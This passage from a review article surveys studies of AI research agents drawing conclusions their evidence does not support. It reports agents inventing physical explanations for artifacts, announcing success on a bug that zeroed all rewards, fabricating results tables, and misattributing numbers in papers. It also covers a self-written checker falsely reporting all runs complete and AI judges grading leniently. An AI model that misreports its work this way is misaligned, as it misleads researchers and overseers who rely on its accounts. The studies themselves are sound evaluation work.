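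Finding the faults took about two days for the kernels and more than three years for the cancer study, even though Poore and colleagues had shared much of their data. Running a kernel takes moments and gives a clear result. Recounting the cancer reads meant downloading the original sequences of more than a thousand samples. It also took people who knew how badly human DNA has contaminated bacterial databases, and Kraken itself had come from one of the critics' laboratories.

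All three claims were also prominent enough that experts checked them without being asked. Two had appeared in *Nature*, and the third, if true, would have made AI much cheaper to run. Most papers by research agents will attract far less attention, so the same faults could go unnoticed in them for much longer, even if the agents released every file.

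## Explaining an unexpected result instead of testing it

Few people will check most papers by research agents, so an agent's first response to a surprising result matters a lot. It can look for a fault, run another test, or write an explanation and move on. The last option is easy for language models, which can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

A post hoc explanation is one that someone thinks of after seeing a result and does not test on new data. It is fine to think of an explanation afterwards and then test it. The astronomers at Parkes suspected microwave ovens only after they had recorded perytons, but they then checked whether opening an oven door would produce new ones. Blondlot's colleagues blamed their failed trials on fatigue but did not repeat them after a rest.

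The difference matters because a story written to fit a result gets almost no support from that result. Suppose R is a real effect, A is an artifact, and D is the result. By Bayes' rule,

P(R|D) / P(A|D) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(D|R) / P(D|A)]

If a real effect (R) and an artifact (A) would both have produced the result D, the likelihood ratio P(D | R) / P(D | A) is 1, and the odds on R stay the same however good the explanation based on R is. A new measurement changes the odds if R and A predict different outcomes. If the observed outcome had a probability of 0.9 under R and 0.1 under A, the odds on R rise ninefold.

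Post hoc explanation also differs from lying, because people who explain a result too quickly usually believe their explanation, as Blondlot seems to have. It is hard to say what a language model believes, so researchers compare its explanations with its data instead. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines a related fault, post hoc selection, in which a system chooses what to report after seeing the results. A result selected this way may come with no explanation.

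### A simulated particle detector

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) tested agents' explanations on a problem with well-understood physics. The agents worked with a simulation of a single light sensor in glacial ice, like those in neutrino telescopes. Fast charged particles emit a faint glow in ice, called Cherenkov light, and the sensor records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether arrival times alone can distinguish muons from electrons.

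A muon travels through the ice in a long straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. Only a short stretch of its track aims light directly at the sensor, so the first photons arrive in a tight bunch. Scattered light, and light from electrons that the muon knocks loose, arrives later in a thin tail. An electron instead sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell them apart is therefore the early fraction:

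f(W) = photons arriving within W nanoseconds of the first / all photons in the event

When W is 1 nanosecond and the particle passes 10 meters from the sensor, this is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. An alternative is σ, the standard deviation of the arrival times in an event. Muons have a larger σ than electrons at 20 and 25 meters, but at 10 meters their σ values are almost equal.

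Eulig ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt. Each agent could run six simulations of 50 events and write its own analysis code, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

| Prompt | What it contained | Faulty Claude runs | Faulty Gemini runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | The research question and instructions for the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
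| Five steps | The question, fixed distances and a required procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula supplied | The early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background | One roughly correct claim and one false claim about the physics | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

A run counted as faulty if the agent's result held up when recomputed from its own data, but the agent either defended it with physics that the data contradicted or stated it as a general rule when only one or two distances supported it. Runs whose results did not hold up went into a different category. For example, when given the open question, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that its measure separated the particles almost completely at 10 meters. On its own data, the measure ranked a random muon event and a random electron event in the right order 56 percent of the time, compared with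 50 percent for guessing.

#### An artifact explained as physics

In the three faulty runs with the open question, the agents defined early light as light arriving in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own time range. At 10 meters, the early fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, the opposite order from the one-nanosecond fraction. The agents attributed this to the electron's compact shower, which they said concentrates its light at the start.

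The difference was an artifact of the definition. At that distance, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. An event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one, which stretches its time range. Suppose nearly all the photons in an electron event arrive within 40 nanoseconds, but one takes 200. The first quarter of the range is 50 nanoseconds long and includes nearly all the photons. In a muon event without such a late photon, the range might be 40 nanoseconds and its first quarter only 10. At 25 meters, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the fraction was 0.51 for each.

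The agents noticed and reported that their measure got worse with distance, but they did not correct their account of why it worked at 10 meters. None of the three computed the fraction for a fixed window on the same data, which would have reversed the order and exposed the mistake.

#### Run 19

Run 19 used the prompt with the partly false background. The background said that σ should be larger for muons, which is true at the two longer distances, and that electrons should produce more of their light early, which is false. The agent measured both and rejected the false claim. The other four Claude agents with this prompt did the same, and so did both Gemini models.

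The agent in run 19 measured these early fractions, with a window of one nanosecond:

| Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 meters | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 meters | 0.363 | 0.338 |

Muons have a higher early fraction at every distance, although the last gap is too small to mean much with so few photons. The agent nevertheless dismissed this measure, saying its direction was unreliable, and chose σ as the best one. It explained that light from different points along the muon's track produces "a 10–15 ns intrinsic arrival-time spread".

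According to Eulig, this explanation implies that σ should separate the particles best at the closest distance. But the agent's own figures at 10 meters were 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, which is almost no separation. Eulig also objects that 6.73 is well below the claimed 10 to 15. That objection is weaker, because the agent may have meant the full range of arrival times, and times spread evenly over 15 nanoseconds have a standard deviation of only 15/√12, or about 4.3.

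The agent could have run a simple test on its own files to find out where the muons' σ comes from. When Eulig removed the latest 5 percent of photons from each event, the average σ for muons at 10 meters fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Most of the spread therefore came from a few late photons, and the shape of the track contributed little.

### Moving the claim to a new setting

Eulig proposes what the paper calls a regime-shift check, which tests an agent's explanation under conditions the agent did not use to support it:

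1. Find the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Use it to predict which particle will score higher at another distance.
3. Look up the result at that distance, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

This check flagged four of the seven faulty runs. Eulig caught the other three by recomputing the early fraction with a fixed window, which works only if someone already knows a good measure. Neither check can show that an explanation is right, because a wrong explanation may happen to predict correctly in every case anyone tests.

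The two checks together caught every faulty run, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs and acknowledges that this result does not show how well they would detect new cases. The first check also leaves room for judgement about how specific the prediction must be. In run 19 the muons had a slightly larger σ at 10 meters, so a prediction about direction alone would have passed. The prediction would have failed only if it had included how big the difference should be.

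The new data may also be noisy. In its run with the partly false background, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a larger σ for muons at 10 meters (8.30 against 6.90) and 20 meters (12.32 against 5.94), but a smaller one at 25 meters (8.04 against 8.89). It attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering" and still called σ a robust indicator. When Eulig pooled the data from many runs, muons had the larger σ at 25 meters too. The reversal was a statistical fluctuation, so the agent had invented a physical cause for noise, and the check had flagged the run because of the same noise. The order was reversed in 5 of 26 runs at that distance, so a check that relied on one such run would reject a correct prediction about one time in five. The check would need more than 50 events to be dependable.

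### The five-step procedure and the small sample

None of the five Claude runs that used the five-step procedure was faulty. The agents had to plan their plots, run the simulations, refine the plots, write a section called "What could be wrong", and only then state their conclusions. For each conclusion, they had to name one way it could be an artifact of their analysis and one way it could fail under other conditions. The result is encouraging because such instructions are easy to add.

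However, four of the five agents gave up on arrival times at the fourth step. Three counted photons instead and one used a statistical classifier, and none gave a physical explanation for its final choice. A run without an explanation cannot be faulty under Eulig's definition, so the procedure worked partly by getting agents to claim less. This is safer but did not answer the question about arrival times. The procedure also failed to prevent the fault in either Gemini model.

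There were too few runs to show that the procedure helped, even with Claude. If three faulty runs were distributed at random among the ten runs that used either the open question or the five steps, all three would fall in the open-question group one time in twelve. The five-step prompt also made agents test 25 meters, where weak measures tend to fail, and that may have mattered more than the steps.

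Eulig claims only that the fault exists, which the runs demonstrate. The rate of 4 in 20 is a poor guide to how common it is, because five of the 20 agents received the answer in the prompt. One person classified all the runs, and all the runs involved the same simulation. Eulig also did not verify that the agents' written explanations matched the reasoning behind their choices, so the study cannot fully separate mistaken explanations from insincere ones.

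A larger study with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, suggests that related faults are common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyzed 800 runs, in which eight models each attempted 100 research tasks. Agents overclaimed in 78.1 percent of the runs, and in 77.5 percent their conclusions did not match their methods. In 82.5 percent, they recognized a problem but did not correct it. These categories are broader than Eulig's, since an agent can overclaim without explaining anything.

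### Kosmos and the accuracy of interpretations

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, was also better at analyzing data than at explaining what the results meant. It takes a dataset and a research objective, alternates between data analysis and literature searches for up to 12 hours, and writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

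The study gives only percentages for each type of statement, but these fit the following counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

The overall figure of 79.4 percent hides the lower accuracy of the interpretations, which are usually what make a report interesting. With only 19 interpretations in the sample, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Still, if the statements are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between interpretation and data analysis only about one time in fifty. A wrong interpretation is not always a post hoc explanation, because Kosmos sometimes tests its ideas.

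In one case, Kosmos tested an idea with data that could not settle the question. From measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, it concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To rule out that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch, it looked for correlations between nucleotides and their raw materials and found no strong ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset recorded only the amount of each chemical. Ruling out new production would require measuring how fast the cells were making nucleotides. The conclusion about recycling did agree with the human researchers' analysis of the same data.

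### An error of exactly zero

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how a team of six agents attempted four machine-learning projects, three of which failed. One failed project tested a new way to train a world model, a program that learns to predict what will happen in an environment. The model was supposed to learn from rewards for doing a task well, but a coding agent had accidentally replaced all the rewards with zeros.

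The agents measured performance with the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |prediction − true value|

A program that always predicts zero gets a perfect score if every true value is zero, which is presumably why the error was exactly 0. The agent reported, "Hypothesis successfully validated!" and wrote that the new method matched the standard one. But the standard method was scoring less than a tenth of its published performance, and another bug kept the new training signal from reaching the part of the program it was meant to train.

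The agent should have treated an error of exactly zero as suspect, because real predictions are almost never perfect. It could have run a negative control in minutes by scoring a program that always outputs zero. Such a program has learned nothing, but it would presumably have scored just as well.

An evaluation agent later in the same system caught the failure, rating the implementation poorly and rejecting the comparison as invalid. In other cases the automated evaluation missed obvious failures, which Trehan and Chopra attribute to its reliance on the coding agent's summaries. They recommend checking the raw logs instead, since a summary may already contain the wrong explanation.

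The agents dealt with an unexpected result much better in the project that succeeded. They had hoped to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into breaking its rules, by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt were inconsistent. When this did not work, one agent proposed investigating the failure and made new predictions, including that the method would also fail on a second collection of prompts. It did, and across both collections it missed 85 to 98 percent of the jailbreaks, mainly because well-trained models tend to refuse in the same standard words every time, so their answers look consistent. A conference for papers by AI systems accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions. But people had to point out meaningless outputs that the agents had missed and tone down exaggerated claims in the draft.

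These four projects are case studies, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often agents declare success after a failure.

### Bugs presented as insights

According to Eulig, Lu and colleagues list "bug-as-insight reframing" among the failures of automated research systems such as The AI Scientist. The term refers to an agent writing up a fault in its own code as a finding. The term does not appear in the main text of their *Nature* article, which lists wrong implementations, errors in experiments and hallucinations, and refers readers to the supplementary information for a full analysis. The main text supports the claim that The AI Scientist's code often had bugs, but describes no case in which the system presented a bug as a finding.

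*The AI Scientist* (2024), an earlier paper about the same system, does describe a similar case. The system wrote a manuscript about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It had split a model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and it credited this division for the improved results. But because of a coding error, the layer meant to enlarge the second branch's input did not do so. The developers suspected that the model improved because it could divide the work between two specialized parts, whatever input each received. They also formed this explanation after seeing the result, and they noted that it needed more rigorous investigation.

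In the same manuscript, the system also misreported a rise in error on one dataset, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a 3.3 percent improvement.

Bugs can also lead agents to false negative findings. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that concluded a method "doesn't scale" after its program ran out of memory. The program was storing a large matrix that it did not need. Once that was fixed, the method ran and clearly outperformed the baseline. Such a mistake is harder to catch than a false discovery because the agent abandons the method, leaving no surprising claim for anyone to check. The agents that mistook rate-limit errors for a collapse of self-improvement made a similar mistake, though those errors came from someone else's server.

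When the explanation is an equation, a good fit can hide an error. In *From Data to Theory* (2026), agents tried to work out equations used in materials science. One agent's wrong version of Kuhn's equation, which relates the energy gap of a chain-like molecule to its length, fitted the data almost as well as the correct one. Their R² values, which measure how much of the variation a formula accounts for, differed by 0.0006. On more open-ended problems, the agents proposed very different formulas in different runs and reported success every time. At most one of several conflicting formulas can be right, so a report of success was not evidence that a formula was correct.

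### Possible causes

Trehan and Chopra believe that agents are too optimistic because developers train language models on human ratings, which favor agreeable answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing versions of the same model with and without that training. Eulig's results count against the simplest version of the idea, because all seven agents given the partly false background contradicted the prompt. Agents may still be biased in favor of their own work, as run 19 suggests, even if they will correct a user.

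Another proposed cause is that the task demands a finished paper. Some direct evidence supports this, though it concerns invented results more than explanations. The developers of The AI Scientist at first told it always to include ablation studies, which remove parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up a whole table of results. According to *The AI Scientist*, the developers solved the problem by telling it to report only results it had observed. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that a similar instruction was not enough for a later system, which still described experiments that nobody had run and also made plausible claims about figures that did not support them.

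Eulig's prompts give little evidence that requesting an explanation affects whether agents give a faulty one. The prompt with the partly false background included an explicit request for a physical explanation, and one of the five Claude runs was faulty. The open question included no such request, but three agents volunteered wrong explanations. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

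A third possibility is that agents know too little about their apparatus. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that when an experiment fails, an agent should determine whether the hypothesis was wrong or the fault lay in the procedure, materials, instrument or analysis. To do this, the agent needs some idea of how each can go wrong. When Eulig supplied the physics of the detector, all five Claude agents used the early fraction correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 meters. But the prompt also supplied the formula, so this result doesn't show that the background knowledge alone was enough.

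Other runs suggest that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Two of the agents with the five-step procedure correctly explained the muons' late photons, but neither then chose the narrow time window that this explanation implies. The simulator also labeled every photon with its origin, and 20 to 30 percent of the photons in muon events came from secondary electrons. In 16 of the 20 Claude runs, the agent never mentioned these electrons as a contribution to the muon's timing, although the information was in its files.

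More time and computing power may not help much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Their recurring faults included unimaginative responses to flaws in the research design and difficulty backing out of dead ends.

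The evidence best fits the idea that agents often could test an explanation but do not unless the task requires it. The memory error had a simple fix once someone looked for the cause, and the data that contradicted run 19 were already in the agent's table. No experiment has isolated this cause, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could give agents the same problem with and without an instruction to test their explanation at one new setting, then count how many withdraw it when the prediction fails.

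## Whether an agent's conclusions follow its evidence

To catch an artifact, an agent has to notice that something is wrong and then change its conclusion. Larger studies from 2026 give a better idea of how often agents fail to do this, and which step they usually miss, than a single case such as Eulig's run 19. These studies include runs in which an agent noticed a problem, wrote it down and kept its answer anyway.

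### Evidence that agents collected and did not use

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in an unknown solution. To study the agents' reasoning, the team used a language model to label each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgment in the written records of 626 runs, and to mark which depended on which.

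In 68 percent of these records, the agent collected at least one piece of evidence that it never used. In 26 percent, the agent revised a hypothesis after finding evidence against it.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound from its spectra. It suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

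The percentages are harder to interpret than this run. The 26 percent is a share of all records, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so agents may have accepted a larger share of the refutations they met. A record counts toward the 68 percent if the agent left even one result unused, so the figure depends on how much an agent does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models and tended to make the most tool calls. It left evidence unused in 81 percent of its records, compared with 35 percent for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, but it also revised hypotheses in 41 percent of its records, compared with 13 percent.

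The labeling may also have inflated the 68 percent figure. Evidence counted as unused if it had no link to a later step, and the labeling model had instructions to leave out uncertain links. Three experts checked 25 records and agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the links the model drew, without looking for missing ones. A more telling figure is the share of records in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised the hypothesis nor proposed an alternative. That share was 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

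These models were already old when the study appeared in April 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The version of GPT-4o dated from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

Ríos-García and colleagues also concluded that better scaffolds would not solve the problem. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the language model calls tools. A scaffold designed to make the model revise its beliefs might matter more.

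In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a scaffold that requires an agent to give each hypothesis a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence that has passed a validation step. The agent can call a hypothesis refuted only once its probability is 0.2 or lower. They tested the scaffold with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystal structures. In three runs with an ordinary planning scaffold, the agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on stating how a result had changed its beliefs. With the new scaffold, it rejected some of its own hypotheses, including a plausible electronic explanation whose probability fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

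Part of the contrast arises because the planning scaffold had no place to record a probability. The agent also never rejected a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that those hypotheses may have deserved their high ratings, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough.

### Questions with edited data

The evidence an agent cites in its written record may not have determined its answer. Researchers can test this directly by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they specified in advance a statistic that would decide the answer. They then edited the data files and recomputed the statistic to confirm that each edit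 had worked.

One question is which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li removed the evidence in one version by deleting PECAM1 from the files. They reversed it in another by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a muscle gene, in every cell, so that the data pointed to PAX7. In a control version, they only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed some labels. Across all the questions, the Claude agents gave the same answer to the control version as to the original 98 percent of the time, the same rate at which two runs on the original agreed.

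After the gene PECAM1 was deleted from the dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it "is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". The benchmark gave the answer full marks. Wood tested N-rays in the same way. He removed the prism, and the observers still reported seeing the spectrum.

Zhang and Li use a stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, which gives credit for a question only if the agent meets three conditions:

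- It answers correctly on the original data.
- When the evidence is missing, it changes its answer or says that the data cannot support one.
- When the evidence points to another option, it chooses that option.

The Claude agents were right 95 percent of the time when they had the data and 83 percent of the time when they had only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 percent.

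| Model | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed data (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. With so few models and 18 questions, the reversed ranking could be chance. Part of Haiku's lead also came from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence was missing but didn't say why. If the scoring requires the agent to say that the data are insufficient, all the models score between 17 and 28 percent.

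#### When the evidence was missing

In 35 percent of the runs with missing evidence, the Claude agents said that the data could not settle the question. In 84 percent of those runs, they still gave the original answer. The questions offered four genes or cell types and no way to decline, so answering was not necessarily a failure to act on a problem the agents had noticed. They may have ruled out three options and picked the fourth, which is sensible in an exam.

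Zhang and Li repeated the test with a fifth option, that the data were insufficient. Agents chose it in 57 percent of the runs with missing evidence and never when the data were intact. The credit they received for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from the answer format. A paper template with no place for an inconclusive result may affect a research agent similarly.

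#### When the evidence was reversed

The Claude agents followed reversed data in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. Keeping it was not clearly a mistake. In one question, Zhang and Li moved the readings for RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO was highest in cones, correctly concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and still answered rods.

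Bayes' rule supports this answer under reasonable assumptions. Suppose the odds that RHO is a rod gene are 1,000 to 1 before the agent opens the file, and that one file in 100 contains a mix-up of this kind. The probability that the file shows RHO in cones is then about 0.01 if RHO is a rod gene and nearly 1 if it is a cone gene. Seeing this result lowers the odds to 10 to 1, still in favor of rods. An agent that abandoned established biology whenever a file contradicted it would report many mislabeled columns as discoveries.

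This defense covers only some of the runs. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with the data. The agents were also only slightly more likely to follow a reversal that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell type proportions, which they did in 67 percent of runs. Zhang and Li add that the agents were selective, doubting exactly the evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

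Each agent had to rate how well the data supported its answer, and these ratings were more informative than the answers. Among the runs that kept the original answer after the data were reversed, 13 percent claimed full support, compared with 84 percent of those that followed the data. The answers alone don't show this difference, and neither did the benchmark's scores. The benchmark gave credit for the original answer, so a run that followed the reversed data scored below one that ignored it nearly nine times in ten. Language-model judges that could read the agent's analysis made the same mistake until Zhang and Li told them that matching the official answer was not enough.

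### Why hiding gene names changed the answers

For ten questions that named genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with an arbitrary code such as G21386, both in the data and in the question. The measurements stayed the same, and so did the answer they supported. The Claude agents' results changed as follows:

| Measure | Real gene names (%) | Codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
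| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

When a gene has a familiar name, the model can answer from what it learned about the gene in training instead of from the file. It has learned nothing about G21386, so it can learn which cells use that gene only from the file. Without data, the agents did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. With data, they were almost as accurate as before, so they had been able to do the analysis. Inability to read the data therefore cannot explain why they had so often ignored the reversed evidence.

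The experiment does not settle whether the agents had been stubborn or reasonably suspicious of the data. In the Bayesian calculation, hiding the name reduces the starting odds from 1,000 to 1 to about even, so the reversed data easily outweigh the prior. But hiding the name also removes the only sign that the data are wrong, since nobody can recognize a mislabeled column without its label. Zhang and Li therefore call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation and do not claim it is the only one.

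Codes helped less when the evidence was missing. Credit for the original answer fell only from 79 to 52 percent. This was because an agent could still check the three remaining genes, find that none fitted and choose the missing one.

The agents could not rely on remembered facts to solve four invented genetics problems. In one, Zhang and Li swapped two groups of measurements, which should reverse the sign of the difference between them. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87, but the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Overall, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53 percent of cases, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47 percent). On these problems, the agents generally responded to the data but analyzed it imprecisely.

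Prior knowledge is most likely to hide an artifact in a well-studied field. An agent working there may already know the textbook answer and, like Einstein and de Haas, stop looking for errors once it gets the result it expects.

### Papers that did not match the work

A typical run on the single-cell questions took about half a minute, whereas *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents open research problems and no time limit. Ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and specified what a successful one would have to do. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted as judge and compared each paper with its code and logs.

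No paper met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. The description did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

Some of the discrepancies are small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the judge's verdicts and describes, for example, a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Papers almost never failed the criteria designed to catch outright cheating, such as typing results into the code.

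The check was also very strict, because each paper faced about 18 integrity criteria on average and failed if it missed one. An agent with a 95 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass only about 40 percent of the time (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40). A paper could therefore fail without being mostly false, but readers could not rely on the 114 failed papers alone to learn what the agent had done.

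#### The checker that reported 41 of 41

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58 of them. The agent ran a limited check and treated it as proof that the whole task was complete, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. One of their examples, from Claude Fable 5, went like this:

1. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7.
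2. It wrote a program to launch the experiments, but included these families only at setting 7.
3. It wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and took the list of experiments from the launching program.
4. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, with nothing missing.
5. In later reviews, the agent went on trusting the checker.

The four experiments at setting 6 had never run. The checker could detect an experiment that had started and crashed, but not one that was missing from the list. If Claude Fable 5 had compared the list with its original plan, it would presumably have found only 41 of the 45 planned experiments. Sakana's kernel test had a flaw similar to the checker's, since it compared the correct answer with itself.

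Lee and colleagues also criticize agents for giving up too early, which they saw in 34 of the 64 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its new method missed its efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials. It acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper. The scientist who proposed the problem had reason to be disappointed, but the agent's conclusion followed its evidence, so the paper did not add a false discovery to the literature.

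### Tracing numbers to the runs that produced them

When a number in an agent's paper has no support, the agent may have invented it or copied it from the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that were not results. Of the rest, 158 came from the result the paper described, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 were not in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files under another experiment, run or metric.

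One paper reported an error of 0.045 for a new method, but the matching number in the files was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another attributed the baseline's accuracy of 0.9992 to the new method. Both numbers appear to be real measurements that were described incorrectly.

The estimate of four in five is less certain than these examples, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by altering the last digits of reported numbers, and 88 percent of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files. One of the 47 numbers, 1.57, was supposed to measure the extra operations in a quantum circuit, but its only match was the time in seconds that a step had taken. The match is probably a coincidence, and the agent may have made the number up. Such unrelated matches were few, so wrong attribution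 is still the likelier explanation for most of the 47.

#### How the provenance checker works

If almost any number can be found somewhere in the files, a useful check has to establish that the number belongs to the result the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program for this that uses no language model:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, together with the surrounding words or the table's row, column and caption.
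2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels, such as a column heading. It ignores the agent's code and prose, because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the words around the number match each entry's label.
5. It repeats the search for ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

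The score in the fourth step is

s = (words in both) / √[(words in either) × (words around the number)]

If eight words surround the number, the label has six words, and the two sets share three, then there are eleven different words and the score is 3/√(11 × 8), or about 0.32. The program certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

In one paper, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". In another paper, it did not certify a result of 0.1000, because although that value appeared 24 times in the files, the best match was a configuration setting.

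The program certified 85 of 211 hand-labeled results, and 78 of those 85 (about 92 percent) were correctly attributed. But it certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace. It often leaves a number uncertified because the sentence contains several numbers or because many results have similar labels. Most uncertified numbers are also correctly attributed, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

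Claude Opus 5.5, given the same extracts as the human labelers, recognized 95 percent of the correctly attributed numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the program accepted at most 7. Among the numbers not used to tune the methods, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. A sensible procedure is to let the program certify what it can and use the model to prioritize the rest for human checking.

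The program will certify a result that was distorted by a loose cable or a faulty script, as long as the agent copied it correctly into the paper.

### A more lenient judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in *Into the Unknown* and one of the agents it judged, and it gave its own papers the best marks. Lee and colleagues compared the grading with the opinions of the scientists who had set the problems, and found good agreement on whether papers had achieved their goals. They asked the scientists about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality, but not whether the numbers matched the logs, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the reliability of the integrity check.

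Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two disagreed on eight papers, and Claude was more lenient on seven of them. Both gave the best marks to OpenAI's agents and the worst to those built on open models, so GPT-6 Astra's higher marks for its own papers are probably not just due to bias.

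Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Claude was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents. Claude failed them on 8.1 percent of the criteria, while GPT-6 Astra failed them on 16.7 percent. The gap was smaller for the other agents, but with 30 papers this pattern could easily be chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files. Nobody has examined the disputed criteria by hand, so Claude may have been too lenient or GPT-6 Astra too strict. The figure of 114 failures depends partly on the choice of judge.

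### Differences between models

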